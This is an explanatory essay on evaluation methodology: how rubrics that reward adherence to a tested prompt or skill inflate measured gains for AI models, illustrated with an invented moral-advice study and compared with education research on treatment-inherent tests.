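# Evaluation rubrics that reward compliance with the intervention being tested

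## How a rubric can score the treatment instead of its result

To test whether an addition to an AI model improves its answers, researchers usually have the model answer the same questions with and without the addition, and a grader scores both sets of answers. The addition may be a prompt, a persona, further training, or a skill (a file of instructions for one kind of work). Open-ended questions have no answer key, so the grader uses a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do. If some rubric items repeat the instructions in the addition, answers written with it will score higher whether or not they are better.

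Suppose a researcher collects 200 moral dilemmas of the sort people bring to a chatbot, such as whether to report a friend who is cheating on benefits. The researcher suspects that the model would give better advice if it reasoned from a recognised ethical theory, and so adds a paragraph to the prompt telling the model to name an ethical framework (such as utilitarianism), state its central principle, and apply that principle to the case. That paragraph is the intervention, or treatment, meaning whatever the study changes. The model also answers the 200 dilemmas without the paragraph, and those answers are the control condition. The outcome the researcher hopes to improve is the quality of the advice.

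The rubric has ten pass-or-fail criteria, worth ten points each. Seven concern the advice, such as whether it gets the facts of the dilemma right, considers everyone with a stake in it, and is something the person could act on. A response meets the other three by naming a framework, stating its principle and applying it. A second language model, the LLM judge, marks every response against all ten criteria and adds up the points.

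Those three items measure adherence, the degree to which the model does what the intervention told it to do. Measuring adherence is reasonable, because if the model had ignored the added paragraph, the study would have tested nothing, and the researcher would want to know that. Psychologists call this a manipulation check, though they disagree about how best to use one. It establishes whether the treatment took hold, not whether it helped. Adherence and good results can each occur without the other. *SkillCoach* (2026), a framework for grading how AI agents use skills, accounts for agents that pass the final test by trial and error without properly using the skill. An answer can also be explicitly utilitarian from the first line and still give terrible advice.

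Including the three items in the total weakens its construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out this idea in 1955 for psychological tests of traits that nobody can observe directly. Kearns (2025) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that people who use a model care less about how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark than about whether it can do mathematics. In the invented study, the total out of 100 is meant to measure the quality of moral advice, but thirty of its points measure something else.

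### The arithmetic of the inflation

Let w be the share of the rubric's points that sits on adherence criteria. Then

score change = w × (change in adherence) + (1 − w) × (change in quality)

where both changes are differences between the treated and the control condition, in percentage points. This is bookkeeping and makes no assumption about whether the treatment works. If reasoning from a framework really did improve the advice, the seven quality items would pick up the improvement and it would appear in the second term.

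In the invented study, w is 0.3. Suppose that control answers meet the adherence criteria 5% of the time, since a model rarely names an ethical theory unless instructed to, and that treated answers meet them 95% of the time. Suppose also that the advice is equally good in both conditions, meeting 60% of the quality items. The control score is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 60 = 43.5, and the treated score is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5. The treated score is 27 points higher with no gain in quality.

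Researchers often express such a gap as an effect size, the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation within groups, so that they can compare studies that use different scales. If the ten items are independent, the standard deviation follows from their pass rates. An item with pass rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for an adherence item, whether its pass rate is 5% or 95%, and 0.24 for a quality item. The variances of the three adherence items and seven quality items sum to 1.8225, so the standard deviation is 1.35 items, or 13.5 points. The effect size is therefore 27 / 13.5 = 2.0. If scores were normally distributed, the average treated answer would score higher than about 98% of control answers.

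The rubric items are probably not independent. An answer that names a framework will usually state its principle too, and a model that misreads a dilemma will probably fail several quality items together. This correlation widens the spread of scores within each group, which lowers the effect size. In the extreme case, where the three adherence items always pass or fail together and so do the seven quality items, the standard deviation is about 35 points and the effect size about 0.8. Correlation between items doesn't change the difference in means, which stays at 27 points.

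The total can even rise while the advice gets worse. The adherence items add 27 points, and each point of lost quality lowers the total by 0.7, so quality could fall by up to 38 points, from 60% to 22%, and the total would still rise. The drop in quality that would leave the total unchanged is w / (1 − w) × (change in adherence), which grows quickly with w.

| Share of points on adherence (w) | Rise in score if quality stays at 60% | Fall in quality that cancels the rise |
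|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 points | 10 points |
| 0.2 | 18 points | 22.5 points |
| 0.3 | 27 points | 38.6 points |
| 0.4 | 36 points | 60 points |

If four of a rubric's ten items measure adherence to the treatment, the treatment could reduce the quality of every answer to zero and still tie with the control condition.

The size of the problem depends on w and on the difference in adherence between the conditions. Because w depends on points rather than the number of items, a single heavily weighted criterion can inflate the result as much as several light ones. If both groups received the instruction and follow it equally well, even a rubric full of adherence criteria does not inflate the difference between them. The inflation comes from combining a rubric that overlaps with the treatment and a control group that never saw the treatment. Education researchers met this combination earlier,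 in trials where the test covered material that only the treated pupils had studied, and some of them would exclude such tests altogether.

### How the overlap gets in

Hardly anyone intends a rubric to reward a model for obeying the prompt under test. This usually happens because of a design step that looks reasonable on its own.

In the clearest case, the researcher writes the rubric with the added paragraph open and copies its instructions into the criteria. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) contains a large automated version of this. Shaposhnikov and colleagues, who work at Tessl, a company that runs a public registry of skills, tested about 500 skills on roughly 1,000 tasks. AI agents read each skill and wrote tasks from its content, together with two rubrics of 100 points each. One rubric scores goal completion, meaning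 whether the agent produced the requested output and whether that output is correct. The other scores instruction following, which covers the preferences written into the skill, such as library choices, naming rules and required steps. Another agent then attempted every task twice, once with the skill and once without it. Shaposhnikov and colleagues examine the two rubrics separately and correctly interpret a large gap on instruction following as a change in behavior, but they also combine the two into one weighted score. If the two rubrics counted equally, w would be 0.5.

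In that pipeline, a quality-control agent discards any task whose description reveals what the rubric contains, so that the agent attempting the task cannot game the rubric. This would be enough in most evaluations, but here the rubric's content comes from the skill, which the treated agent has. The precaution therefore hides the criteria only from the control group, which keeps that group's adherence low and maximizes the difference in adherence between the groups.

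The same study shows that it can be hard to separate criteria that measure adherence from those that measure quality. One of its sample tasks is to repair a script that uses an outdated command-line tool from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the skill being tested teaches the replacement tool. The instruction-following rubric gives ten points if the old command appears nowhere in the repaired file. This measures adherence to the skill, but also correctness, since the script had stopped working because it relied on the old command. Another item gives points for relying on a particular environment variable for authentication, which the task description already required of both groups. Items like these partly measure quality, so counting the whole instruction-following rubric toward w would overstate the inflation.

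A prompt and a rubric can overlap without any copying if both are written from the same description. For example, a researcher might write a paragraph on what a good utilitarian adviser does, then have a language model generate the prompt, the test questions and the rubric from it. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of controlling a model's personality by adjusting its internal activations, derives its system prompts, questions and rubric from one description of a trait. *PERSONA* itself raises the problem of "evaluation circularity" and addresses it with human raters, whose scores correlated with those of the main AI judge at 0.91 on average. This is good evidence that the judge applies the rubric as people would, but it can't show whether the rubric is independent of the treatment, because the human raters used the same rubric. That limitation matters little for *PERSONA*, because its claim is that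 the model expresses the trait described.

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) comes closer to the invented study. An and Du took 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed about the better action, and had a language model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) reason through each one as a utilitarian, as a deontologist (for whom duties and prohibitions come first) and as a virtue ethicist. The action it chose became the correct answer for that framework. They then trained a smaller model on some of the dilemmas and measured how strongly its choices on the rest leaned toward the chosen framework. This alignment score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and by 0.450 for deontology. In the formula, w is 1 because adherence is the entire outcome. An and Du claim that the model learned to apply a framework to new cases, which is what their score measures, but showing that its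 moral judgment had improved would take another study.

A rubric can also favour the treatment less obviously, through the choice of criteria. Suppose a rubric's author looks at a few treated answers and a few control answers and turns the differences between them into criteria. Each criterion may seem fair by itself, but together they favour the treatment, because the author chose them on the basis that treated answers meet them. Some automated methods come close to this by accident. The rubric-writing prompt in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes the responses that the rubric will be used to grade, though it doesn't label any of them as treated.

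Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately score the treatment in *SkillForgeBench*, a benchmark of 842 office and programming tasks, each built around a skill. To write the rubric for a task, they had a strong reference agent carry it out once with the skill and once without. Another agent compared the two runs and drafted criteria from the differences, and two human experts then split, filtered and reworded the drafts. According to the drafting agent's instructions, the difference between the runs is what the skill adds, and it "becomes the criteria". If a weaker model without the skill scores zero on every skill-specific criterion, that is "correct by design". The gap between a model's scores with and without the skill estimates what the instructions call "skill uptake", or adherence.

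The drafting agent sorts behaviors into those the skill causes, those both runs share, and failures the skill prevents. None of these classes covers anything the run without the skill did better. The wording of the tasks also favors the run with the skill, and this gap is described in the instructions as "the whole point". Li and colleagues had the task-writing agent use the skill's phrases without explaining them, so that an agent with the skill would recognise them and an agent without it would read them as ordinary, slightly vague language and drift.

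How much this inflates scores in practice is less clear than the design suggests. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 met 85.7% of the criteria for finished work with the skill and 79.8% without it. The runs without the skill would have scored far lower if every criterion had required knowledge found only in the skill, so the shared criteria and the experts' filtering evidently helped. The gap is wider when a task counts only if it meets every criterion, with 40.9% of tasks passing with the skill and 21.7% without. Under that rule, one criterion that an agent could not have guessed is enough to fail otherwise good work.

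In studies of alignment, the effort to make models act on human values, the overlap is often in the judge's instructions. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained models to draft an answer, criticise the draft against a written list of principles, and revise it. Their judge uses the same list to compare two answers. This comparison has no explicit w, but the judge's task is to decide which answer conforms better to the principles, so the weight on adherence is close to 1. Bell and colleagues state that they set out to measure conformance to the principles, not general human preference. They also gave the principles to their main baseline, the untrained model with a system prompt. The trained models won between 82.5% and 94.7% of the comparisons with this baseline on principles that were not used in training, and these wins cannot be explained by only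 one side having the list.

Another of their comparisons gives a rough idea of how much lacking the principles hurts a model's results. They compared a trained model with a rival trained by Constitutional AI, an older method that fixes the principles during training, and ran the rival both with and without the current principles in its prompt. On finance questions, the new model won 59.0% of comparisons when the rival had the principles and 78.8% when it did not, so almost twenty points of the second figure came from the judge applying principles the rival had not been given. On medical questions the difference was under five points (72.4% against 76.9%), and on general questions there was practically none. The inflation therefore depends a good deal on how far the principles depart from what a model would do anyway.

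In the last route, the judge can give credit for the treatment's vocabulary or layout even when every criterion in the rubric is about substance. İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, tested a skill that has a model write code in the manner of Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by trying to refute its own conjectures. Another language model scored the outputs from 0 to 20 without being told which condition each came from. To test the effect of vocabulary alone, İşcan wrote a dummy output that contained the labels for one part of the skill, the "severity" of tests, but no code or procedure. The dummy received 10 of the 20 points for substance, while genuine outputs from the matching version of the skill averaged 14.0. Hiding the condition from the judge did not prevent this, because the vocabulary reveals the condition.

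On this rubric, the mean score rose from 4.62 without the skill to 14.38 with the full skill. A version that kept only the Popperian section headings reached 9.11, nearly half of the total gain. When İşcan ran a strong model's code against unit tests, which don't depend on vocabulary, 95.1% of the programs passed without the skill and 95.7% with it. The two results are not quite comparable, because the rubric scores come from three hand-written cases and the test results from 163 other problems, and a model that already passes 95% of its tests has very little room to improve. İşcan therefore treats the rubric results as exploratory and the test results as a failure to detect a benefit, not as proof that none exists.

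The features that a rubric rewards need not be the treatment's own terms. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a small model argue moral dilemmas from one of five assigned ethical frameworks, and rewarded it for arguments that the model itself preferred when acting as judge. The judge agreed with human preferences in 78.5% of the pairs on which it gave a stable verdict. The reward favoured words of obligation, such as "must" and "should", more strongly than any other stylistic feature they tracked, and the model came to use many more such words. Vocabulary specific to Kantian ethics became rarer, even in answers to Kantian prompts. On a separate test of matching fables to their morals, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. A researcher who graded the training only by the judge's preferences would not have seen that decline.

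Overlap can also run from the rubric to the treatment. If a developer repeatedly revises a skill until it scores well on a rubric, the skill comes to contain the rubric's demands. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, lists as a limitation that a skill optimised this way is tightly coupled to both the rubric and the model.

Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving the treatment's name out of the prompt. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for traces of ethical theories in a model's internal states, uses prompts that never mention a theory. Part of the stated reason is that a prompt beginning "based on utilitarian principles" would test the model's ability to follow instructions and encourage it to match keywords ("utilitarian" with "maximize welfare"). Leaving the name out works for studying what a model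 has already absorbed, but not for testing whether naming the theory helps.

### Why a better judge does not help

Except in the vocabulary route, the inflation does not depend on the judge making any mistake, so it is distinct from the unreliability of AI judges, which has a large literature of its own. In the invented study, the treated answers do name a framework, state its principle and apply it, so a flawless judge would award 43.5 and 70.5.

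Random error works in the opposite direction. Suppose the judge gets each item wrong 10% of the time, at random, in both conditions. An item with a true pass rate of p then passes at a rate of 0.1 + 0.8p, so every difference between the conditions shrinks by a fifth, and the gap of 27 points becomes 21.6. In general, an error rate of e multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e. Averaging the marks of several such judges would leave the expected gap at 21.6 but make the measured gap vary less between runs. If the judges err independently, a majority vote on each item would lower the error rate and move the gap back toward 27. Both remedies make the estimate more precise, but it is still wrong because neither removes the overlap.

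İşcan's judge shows the difference between the two kinds of fault. When it scored the same outputs again, its marks agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.959 (1 would mean that all the variation in marks came from the outputs themselves). Yet it gave half marks to an output with no code in it. Repeatability shows that a judge marks consistently, but not what its marks measure.

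Judges can also err by ignoring the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept medical conversations and responses fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. A judge that applied the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time, but the Gemma model did so in only 16.8% of pairs and LLaMA in 32.2%. This defect is serious, but it would tend to reduce the inflation, since a judge that gives little weight to criteria also gives little weight to those that reward adherence.

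Judges also have general biases. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) names biases toward answers in a certain position, longer answers and the judge's own output. İşcan cites a finding by Wu and Aji that judges rated longer answers with minor factual errors above shorter, correct ones. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports that AI judges of research ideas respond to a proposal's writing as well as its content. Length bias is easy to confuse with rubric overlap. A prompt that asks for a framework, a principle and an application will also produce longer answers, so the treated group's scores may rise for both reasons.

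The judge's preference for length and the rubric's overlap with the treatment are nonetheless different problems with different fixes. The judge would favour longer answers even in a study with no treatment, and deleting the three adherence items would not change that. The overlap comes from the rubric, so it would remain even if every answer were cut to the same length. Bell and colleagues checked for the length preference. Their trained models' final answers were about twice as long as those of a baseline that was explicitly prompted to carry out the same critique and revision. When they looked only at cases where the trained model's answer was shorter, its win rate stayed largely the same. This rules out length as the main explanation for their result, but it has no bearing on the judge's use of the principles, which was by design.

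If a study leaves adherence out of the total score, w is zero and the problem does not arise. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of changing a model's behavior through its internal activations, has the judge score adherence to the target trait, coherence and relevance in three separate calls. A reader can then see whether one score rose as another fell. Judges may still let one quality affect their scores for another.

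### What benchmark authors report about validity

Nobody has measured how common this fault is in AI research. The closest survey, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), addresses the broader question of whether benchmarks measure what their authors say they do. It began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark. For each article, the reviewers recorded the definition of what was being measured, the tasks and scoring used, and the claims based on the results.

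Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the thing they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with several rival meanings or no clear one. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, and the review gives "harmlessness" as an example. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, though the standard for evidence was not high, since an argument that the tasks resemble real work could qualify. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

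Bean and colleagues recommend more statistical testing, and for most purposes they are surely right, but testing would not reveal that the invented study's rubric scores the treatment instead of its result. With 200 answers in each condition, the standard error of the difference is 1.35 points, so the 27-point gap is 20 standard errors and would pass any significance test.

Their more relevant advice is to "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". The main confounder they have in mind is the ability to follow instructions. A reasoning benchmark that requires an awkward output format will give lower scores to models that reason well but format badly, and 21.1% of the benchmarks in the review required some kind of structured output. They suggest testing the unwanted skill separately and reporting a score for each sub-component, which matters for the 61.2% of benchmarks that targeted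 a combination of abilities. Adherence criteria cause the same confounding in the opposite direction, because they add points to the treated group for following instructions, while the format requirement takes points away from models that format badly.

The review is limited as evidence on the narrower question. It mostly covers benchmarks that rank models against one another, normally with the same prompt for every model, rather than experiments in which only one group receives an instruction. Most of the routes described above depend on LLM judges, which did at least some of the scoring in only 17.1% of the benchmarks, while 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against a known answer. The articles reviewed also stop at 2024, before any of the skill, persona and principle studies discussed here appeared.

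## The view that such measures should be excluded

Education researchers have measured the same kind of inflation in school trials. In *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews* (2011), Robert Slavin and Nancy Madden argue that reviewers should leave the tests that cause it out of their results. They had in mind reviews that pool many trials to tell schools which teaching programs work. The What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education founded in 2002, publishes such reviews. Slavin also wrote them for the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, which already excluded these tests.

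Slavin and Madden's main example is Latin lessons, which some people defend because they say Latin improves pupils' English vocabulary. A trial could check this by giving an English vocabulary test to one group that studies Latin and another that doesn't. If it also tested both groups in Latin, the Latin pupils would score far higher, but that would show only that pupils learn some Latin when taught it, which gives a school no reason to put Latin on the timetable. Slavin and Madden imagine an effect size of +2.0 on the Latin test and 0.00 on the vocabulary test. A reviewer of vocabulary programs who averaged the two would report +1.0, a very large effect in education research, for a program that had not improved pupils' English vocabulary.

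Slavin and Madden call the Latin test a treatment-inherent measure, because it covers content that only the treated group studied. A treatment-independent measure covers content that both groups studied. In their view, a high score on a treatment-inherent measure adds nothing to the researchers' assertion that the content matters. An experiment can rarely settle whether pupils ought to learn Latin, or algebra at eleven, because that depends on what is worth knowing. Experiments are much better at comparing two ways of teaching the same content, since any sound test of that content will show which way worked better.

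The motive for using an inherent test is usually innocent. In a column for HuffPost, Slavin described a developer who believes that a new science curriculum covers what pupils should know and so sees nothing wrong with testing them on it. The consequences can still be serious. In 2008 Everyday Mathematics had the only "potentially positive" rating in the Clearinghouse's report on elementary mathematics. The rating rested on one randomized trial, whose only test covered a form of geometry that Everyday Mathematics taught and the control classes did not. Slavin and Madden warn that if such ratings came to matter commercially, developers would commission more such trials, knowing roughly how they would turn out.

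They object to reviews that average inherent measures with independent ones, and ask reviewers who won't exclude inherent measures to at least report them separately. They still accept inherent measures for building theories, for improving a program during its development, and in reports of single studies.

### Four rules for classifying a measure

The Clearinghouse's leaders defended their practice at the time by arguing that tests lie on a continuum, from barely related to the treatment to copied from it, and that nobody can draw a reliable line across it. Slavin and Madden reply that drawing the line is usually easy, and give the four rules that the Best Evidence Encyclopedia used:

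1. If the treated group learned a skill or concept and the control group did not, every measure of it is treatment-inherent.
2. Otherwise, standardized tests, and any other tests that neither the experimenter nor the program's developer wrote, are independent.
3. A test that the experimenter or developer wrote is independent if both groups studied the same content and differed only in how they learned it. If the content differed, the test is inherent.
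4. If the treatment gives pupils a lot of practice with an unusual way of answering, such as a computer-adaptive test, and the control group gets none, then measures that use this format are inherent.

The first rule overrides the second, so even a respected standardized test can be inherent. If a program teaches algebra to sixth graders while the control classes are taught it later, a national algebra test at the end of sixth grade is as one-sided as the Latin test. The test becomes fair once the control pupils have also had their algebra lessons, and it then measures whether starting early helped. In studies of early reading, researchers often teach kindergartners to pick out the sounds in words, find large effects at the end of the year, and then follow the children into first and second grade, when everyone has learned to read.

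### The comparison within the Clearinghouse's reviews

Slavin and Madden applied these rules to the trials the Clearinghouse had accepted by February 2008 for its reports on beginning reading and on elementary and middle school mathematics. They kept every trial with at least one inherent measure and used the effect sizes the Clearinghouse had calculated.

| Trials | Mean effect, treatment-inherent measures | Mean effect, independent measures |
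|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, all seven | +0.45 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics, the five with both kinds | +0.43 | −0.03 |
| Reading, all ten | +0.51 | +0.06 |
| Reading, the five with both kinds | +0.52 | +0.06 |

The trials that used both kinds of measure are the most informative, because the program, the pupils and the teachers were the same for both. In three of the five such mathematics trials, the two kinds of measure showed effects in opposite directions. Connected Mathematics, for example, had an effect of +0.27 on a test that matched its approach and −0.20 on the standardized Iowa Test of Basic Skills.

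The sample has only ten trials, and each average for independent tests is based on just six figures. One of the six reading figures, −0.46, comes from an unusually demanding comparison, and without it the average would be +0.17 instead of +0.06. Trials that used only independent tests were also ineligible for the sample, so the near-zero averages apply to programs whose evaluators chose to use an inherent test, not to school programs in general.

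Slavin and Madden classified the measures themselves, and some of their choices are disputable. In five of the reading trials, they count a test of oral reading fluency as inherent, although the control pupils were presumably learning to read aloud as well. Reclassifying those five results as independent raises both averages, to about +0.62 for inherent measures and +0.16 for independent ones, and leaves the gap between them almost unchanged. The objection that the two categories lack a clear boundary is therefore correct, but how the unclear cases are classified makes little difference in this sample.

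### Daisy Quest

The −0.46 is the figure for Daisy Quest, a computer program that teaches young children phonemic awareness, the ability to hear the separate sounds in a spoken word. In 2001 Mitchell and Fox tested it on kindergarten and first-grade children in three groups. One group used Daisy Quest. Another used mathematics and drawing software and had no lessons in phonemic awareness. Teachers taught the third group the same content as Daisy Quest, without computers. The outcome measures were four tests of the skills that Daisy Quest teaches.

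Daisy Quest had an effect of +0.85 compared with children who had no lessons and −0.46 compared with children who learned from a teacher. Both comparisons used the same Daisy Quest children and the same tests. If scores were about equally spread in all three groups, the teacher's pupils finished roughly 1.3 standard deviations ahead of the untaught children. The tests followed the program's own content, so any bias in them should have helped the Daisy Quest children, who still scored lower than the teacher's pupils.

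Slavin and Madden classify the four tests as inherent in the first comparison and independent in the second. Nobody could have determined this from the tests alone, because the overlap depends on the control condition as much as on the measure. The same was true when Bell and colleagues gave the rival model their principles.

The +0.85 is a real result, and a school that teaches no phonemic awareness and has nobody to teach it might reasonably care about that result. But it doesn't show that Daisy Quest teaches the skill well. Most readers would think that the program does, because the Clearinghouse gave it the top rating, "positive effects". The Clearinghouse based that rating on an average of many inherent measures and a few independent ones.

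### Larger analyses

Later studies cover many more trials, but most classify a test by its author rather than its content, which is easier at scale. The most thorough is *Making Sense of Effect Sizes* (2023), by Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin. According to the education research site EdCentral, it uses 373 studies from the Clearinghouse's files, with 1,553 effect sizes, on reading, behavior, science and mathematics. It classifies a measure as non-independent if the study's authors or the program's developer wrote it. It divides independent measures into broad ones, which cover a whole subject, and narrow ones, which cover part of it.

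Wolf and Harbatkin found larger average effects on the non-independent measures, even after controlling for study quality and program features. Differences in the pupils, or in how faithfully schools carried out the program, did not seem to explain the gap. They concluded that the two kinds of measure capture "partially but minimally overlapping latent constructs", meaning that the abilities they test have little in common. If so, a good result on a developer's test is weak evidence about the abilities that schools are held accountable for.

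Even in a collection of this size, only 67 studies allowed a direct comparison between an independent and a non-independent measure, and only 50 had both in the same subject area. Wolf and Harbatkin often could not inspect the tests, because authors seldom publish the ones they write. They could find out who wrote a test more easily than whether it covered material the control pupils had never seen, so their result is only indirect evidence about overlap.

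Estimates of the gap vary widely. In another HuffPost column, Slavin reported Marta Pellegrini's analysis of every reading and mathematics study the Clearinghouse had accepted. The average effect was +0.52 on tests by researchers or developers and +0.19 on independent tests. The Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* summarizes Cheung and Slavin's review of 645 studies, in which effects were roughly twice as large on experimenter-made tests. In *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, Gilbert and Soland (2026) found a much smaller gap of 0.14 standard deviations across 54 outcomes from 32 randomized trials. The properties of individual test items explained only a little of it.

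All of these gaps run in the same direction. Slavin and Madden's are the largest, at 0.48 in mathematics and 0.45 in reading, probably in part because they looked for a more serious fault, which is testing material that only one group studied. Analyses that sort tests by author combine such tests with researcher-written tests of material both groups studied, which can be fair. Their smaller figures may therefore understate the gap when only one group has seen the material. None of these figures would serve as a correction for AI studies, because the overlap between intervention and measure differs from study to study.

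### What the Clearinghouse now requires

The Clearinghouse has since moved considerably closer to Slavin's position. Its parent agency, the Institute of Education Sciences, cited Slavin's research in *Making Common Measures More Common* when it announced more support for tests that many studies can share. The current rules treat a test's content and its authorship as separate problems.

The rule on content is the stricter one. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Procedures and Standards Handbook* (2022) rejects any outcome measure that is overaligned, which it defines as giving one group an unfair advantage. Its example is a reading test built on passages or vocabulary that only the treated pupils had worked with. It makes an exception for material that has to be taught, such as the alphabet. If every eligible outcome in a study fails this standard or one of the other three, on validity, reliability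 and data collection, the study fails and the review stops. The leaders of the review team decide whether a measure is overaligned and may consult subject experts, so they have more discretion than Slavin and Madden's first rule would give them.

The rule on authorship demotes results from nonindependent measures but does not reject them. A measure is nonindependent if the program's developer made it, or if the study's authors made it and it is not in broader use. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2025) defines broader use as use in at least two studies by separate research teams, neither of which includes a program's developer. A developer's test counts as independent when someone uses it to evaluate another developer's program.

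In literacy, mathematics and general academic achievement, only results on independent measures can count as a study's main findings. Results on other measures are supplemental, and the Clearinghouse bases its effectiveness ratings only on main findings. Everyday Mathematics could not earn its 2008 rating from the same trial today unless other research teams had used the geometry test.

The Clearinghouse applies the restriction only in subjects where researchers already have plenty of accepted independent tests to choose from. That excludes science, writing quality, critical thinking and pupils' behavior, and would surely exclude moral advice from a chatbot too. The ban on overaligned measures applies to every subject, so a researcher who has to write a new test must still keep material from the treatment out of it.

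### Applying the rules to the ethical-framework study

Under the first rule, the three adherence items in the invented study are treatment-inherent, whoever wrote them, because only the treated model's prompt contains the paragraph about frameworks. Suppose a public benchmark for moral advice, written years earlier by people unconnected to the study, gave points for citing an ethical theory. The Clearinghouse would call that benchmark independent, but those points would still be treatment-inherent, because only one group had been told to cite a theory.

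The seven items about the quality of the advice are harder to classify. The researcher wrote them, so the third rule applies, and their classification depends on whether the paragraph changes the method or the content. The researcher hypothesizes that reasoning from a theory leads to better advice, which makes it a method. Both groups face the same dilemmas, and both need to get the facts right and consider everyone affected. On this reading, the seven items are independent. A stricter reviewer could object that the paragraph supplies extra content, but would then have to reject all ten items, leaving the study without an outcome until somebody else wrote a rubric. The milder reading seems right, since none of the seven items mentions anything that the paragraph asks for.

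The fourth rule would exclude items that reward the format of the treated answers. For example, when treated answers come in three labelled parts, the rule would exclude an item on clear structure if the judge in practice gave marks for that layout.

Removing the three inherent items eliminates the 27-point advantage, because both groups meet 60% of the remaining seven criteria. If those seven items are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 percentage points with 200 answers in each condition, so the study would still usually detect a real improvement of six points. That improvement would be harder to detect if the items tended to pass or fail together.

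Slavin and Madden accept inherent measures in single studies, but their objection still applies to the original rubric's total. They would let a researcher report adherence beside the quality score, as a biology teacher might report a test on Pasteur's experiments beside a general science test. They object to averaging the two, and the rubric total is a weighted average, with 30% for adherence and 70% for quality.

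Daisy Quest suggests changing the control condition instead of the rubric. The researcher could tell the control model to decide on its advice first, then name a framework that supports it, state the framework's principle and explain how it applies. Both groups would then meet the three adherence items at about the same rate, so any remaining difference would reflect whether reasoning from the framework improved the advice. Adding a third prompt costs almost nothing, unlike adding a third group of pupils.

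The comparison between pupils and models is weak in several places. A child who has never studied Latin cannot read it, but the untreated model already knows what utilitarianism is and could apply it if asked. A rise on the three adherence items therefore shows only that the model did as it was told, not that it learned something, as the Latin test would show. This makes the case for excluding those items stronger than it was for Latin. A skill file can be closer to a real lesson if it contains facts the model lacks, such as the replacement for an outdated command in Shaposhnikov and colleagues' example.

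Pupils take the test after the lesson, usually without the textbook. A prompted model has the paragraph in its prompt while it writes, so it is more like a pupil who has been given part of the marking scheme. Models trained on a set of principles and then tested without them resemble the pupils more closely.

Exclusion works less well on a rubric than on separate tests. Discarding the Latin test doesn't affect the vocabulary test, but after three rubric items are deleted, the judge still reads the talk of frameworks in the answers while marking the other seven. The effect can be large, since İşcan's dummy output got half marks for substance from vocabulary alone. A researcher who adopts Slavin and Madden's rule would also need to check that adding the framework's terms to an answer, and changing nothing else, doesn't raise the judge's marks for quality.

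The greatest practical difference is in how many independent tests are available. A reviewer of reading programs can exclude a developer's test and still have standardized ones to use. For open-ended work such as moral advice, the researcher's own rubric may be the only measure, so excluding it means either rewriting it or giving up the claim that the advice improved.

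## The view that adherence is a fair outcome

Other evaluators would keep the items that Slavin and Madden want to exclude, and their best arguments also come from education. One is the Clearinghouse leaders' argument that alignment is a continuum with no clear dividing line. Slavin and Madden trace it to Russ Whitehurst, who ran the Institute of Education Sciences in 2006, and to a reply that Rebecca Herman and four colleagues published that year. Herman and her colleagues were replying to a different critic, Alan Schoenfeld, who had accused the Clearinghouse of failing to review mathematics curricula meaningfully. His article and their reply appeared together in a journal of the American Educational Research Association (AERA).

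The argument is harder to dismiss for a rubric than for a Latin test. In the invented study, naming utilitarianism is plainly adherence, and getting the facts of the dilemma right is quality. But one of the seven quality items is whether the answer considers everyone with a stake in the dilemma, which is close to what utilitarianism requires. Suppose the rubric also required a reason that would apply equally to similar cases. Ethical theories supply such reasons, so the added paragraph would probably raise the pass rate, yet many people would say that consistency is part of good advice. Two careful reviewers could classify that item differently, and a single item can matter. Gilbert and Soland cite a reanalysis by Ahmed and colleagues of 15 education trials, in which dropping one test item cut one trial's effect size by 40%.

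Still, alignment can be obvious in some cases even if it is hard to judge in others, and three items that repeat the prompt's instructions are an obvious case. The argument also gives less support to the Clearinghouse's old practice of averaging all measures than its leaders thought. If alignment is a matter of degree, the size of an effect depends partly on how closely the test follows the treatment. Readers need to know how closely, which is a reason to report the total with and without the doubtful items.

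### Material that has to be taught

Nobody can recite the alphabet without having learned it, so a test of reciting it will always favour children who have had lessons. The What Works Clearinghouse still accepts such a test. It treats reading comprehension differently, because children can learn to understand what they read from many different texts, so a test doesn't need to use the passages the treated pupils studied.

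The exemption depends on why the treated group scores higher. Under the handbook, higher scores are a problem if they rise because someone tailored the test to the treatment, because the format was familiar, or for other reasons "besides learning educationally relevant material". A reviewer therefore has to judge whether the content is worth knowing. Slavin and Madden thought an experiment could rarely settle that question. Under their first rule, an alphabet test is treatment-inherent if the control children had no alphabet lessons, however useful the alphabet is.

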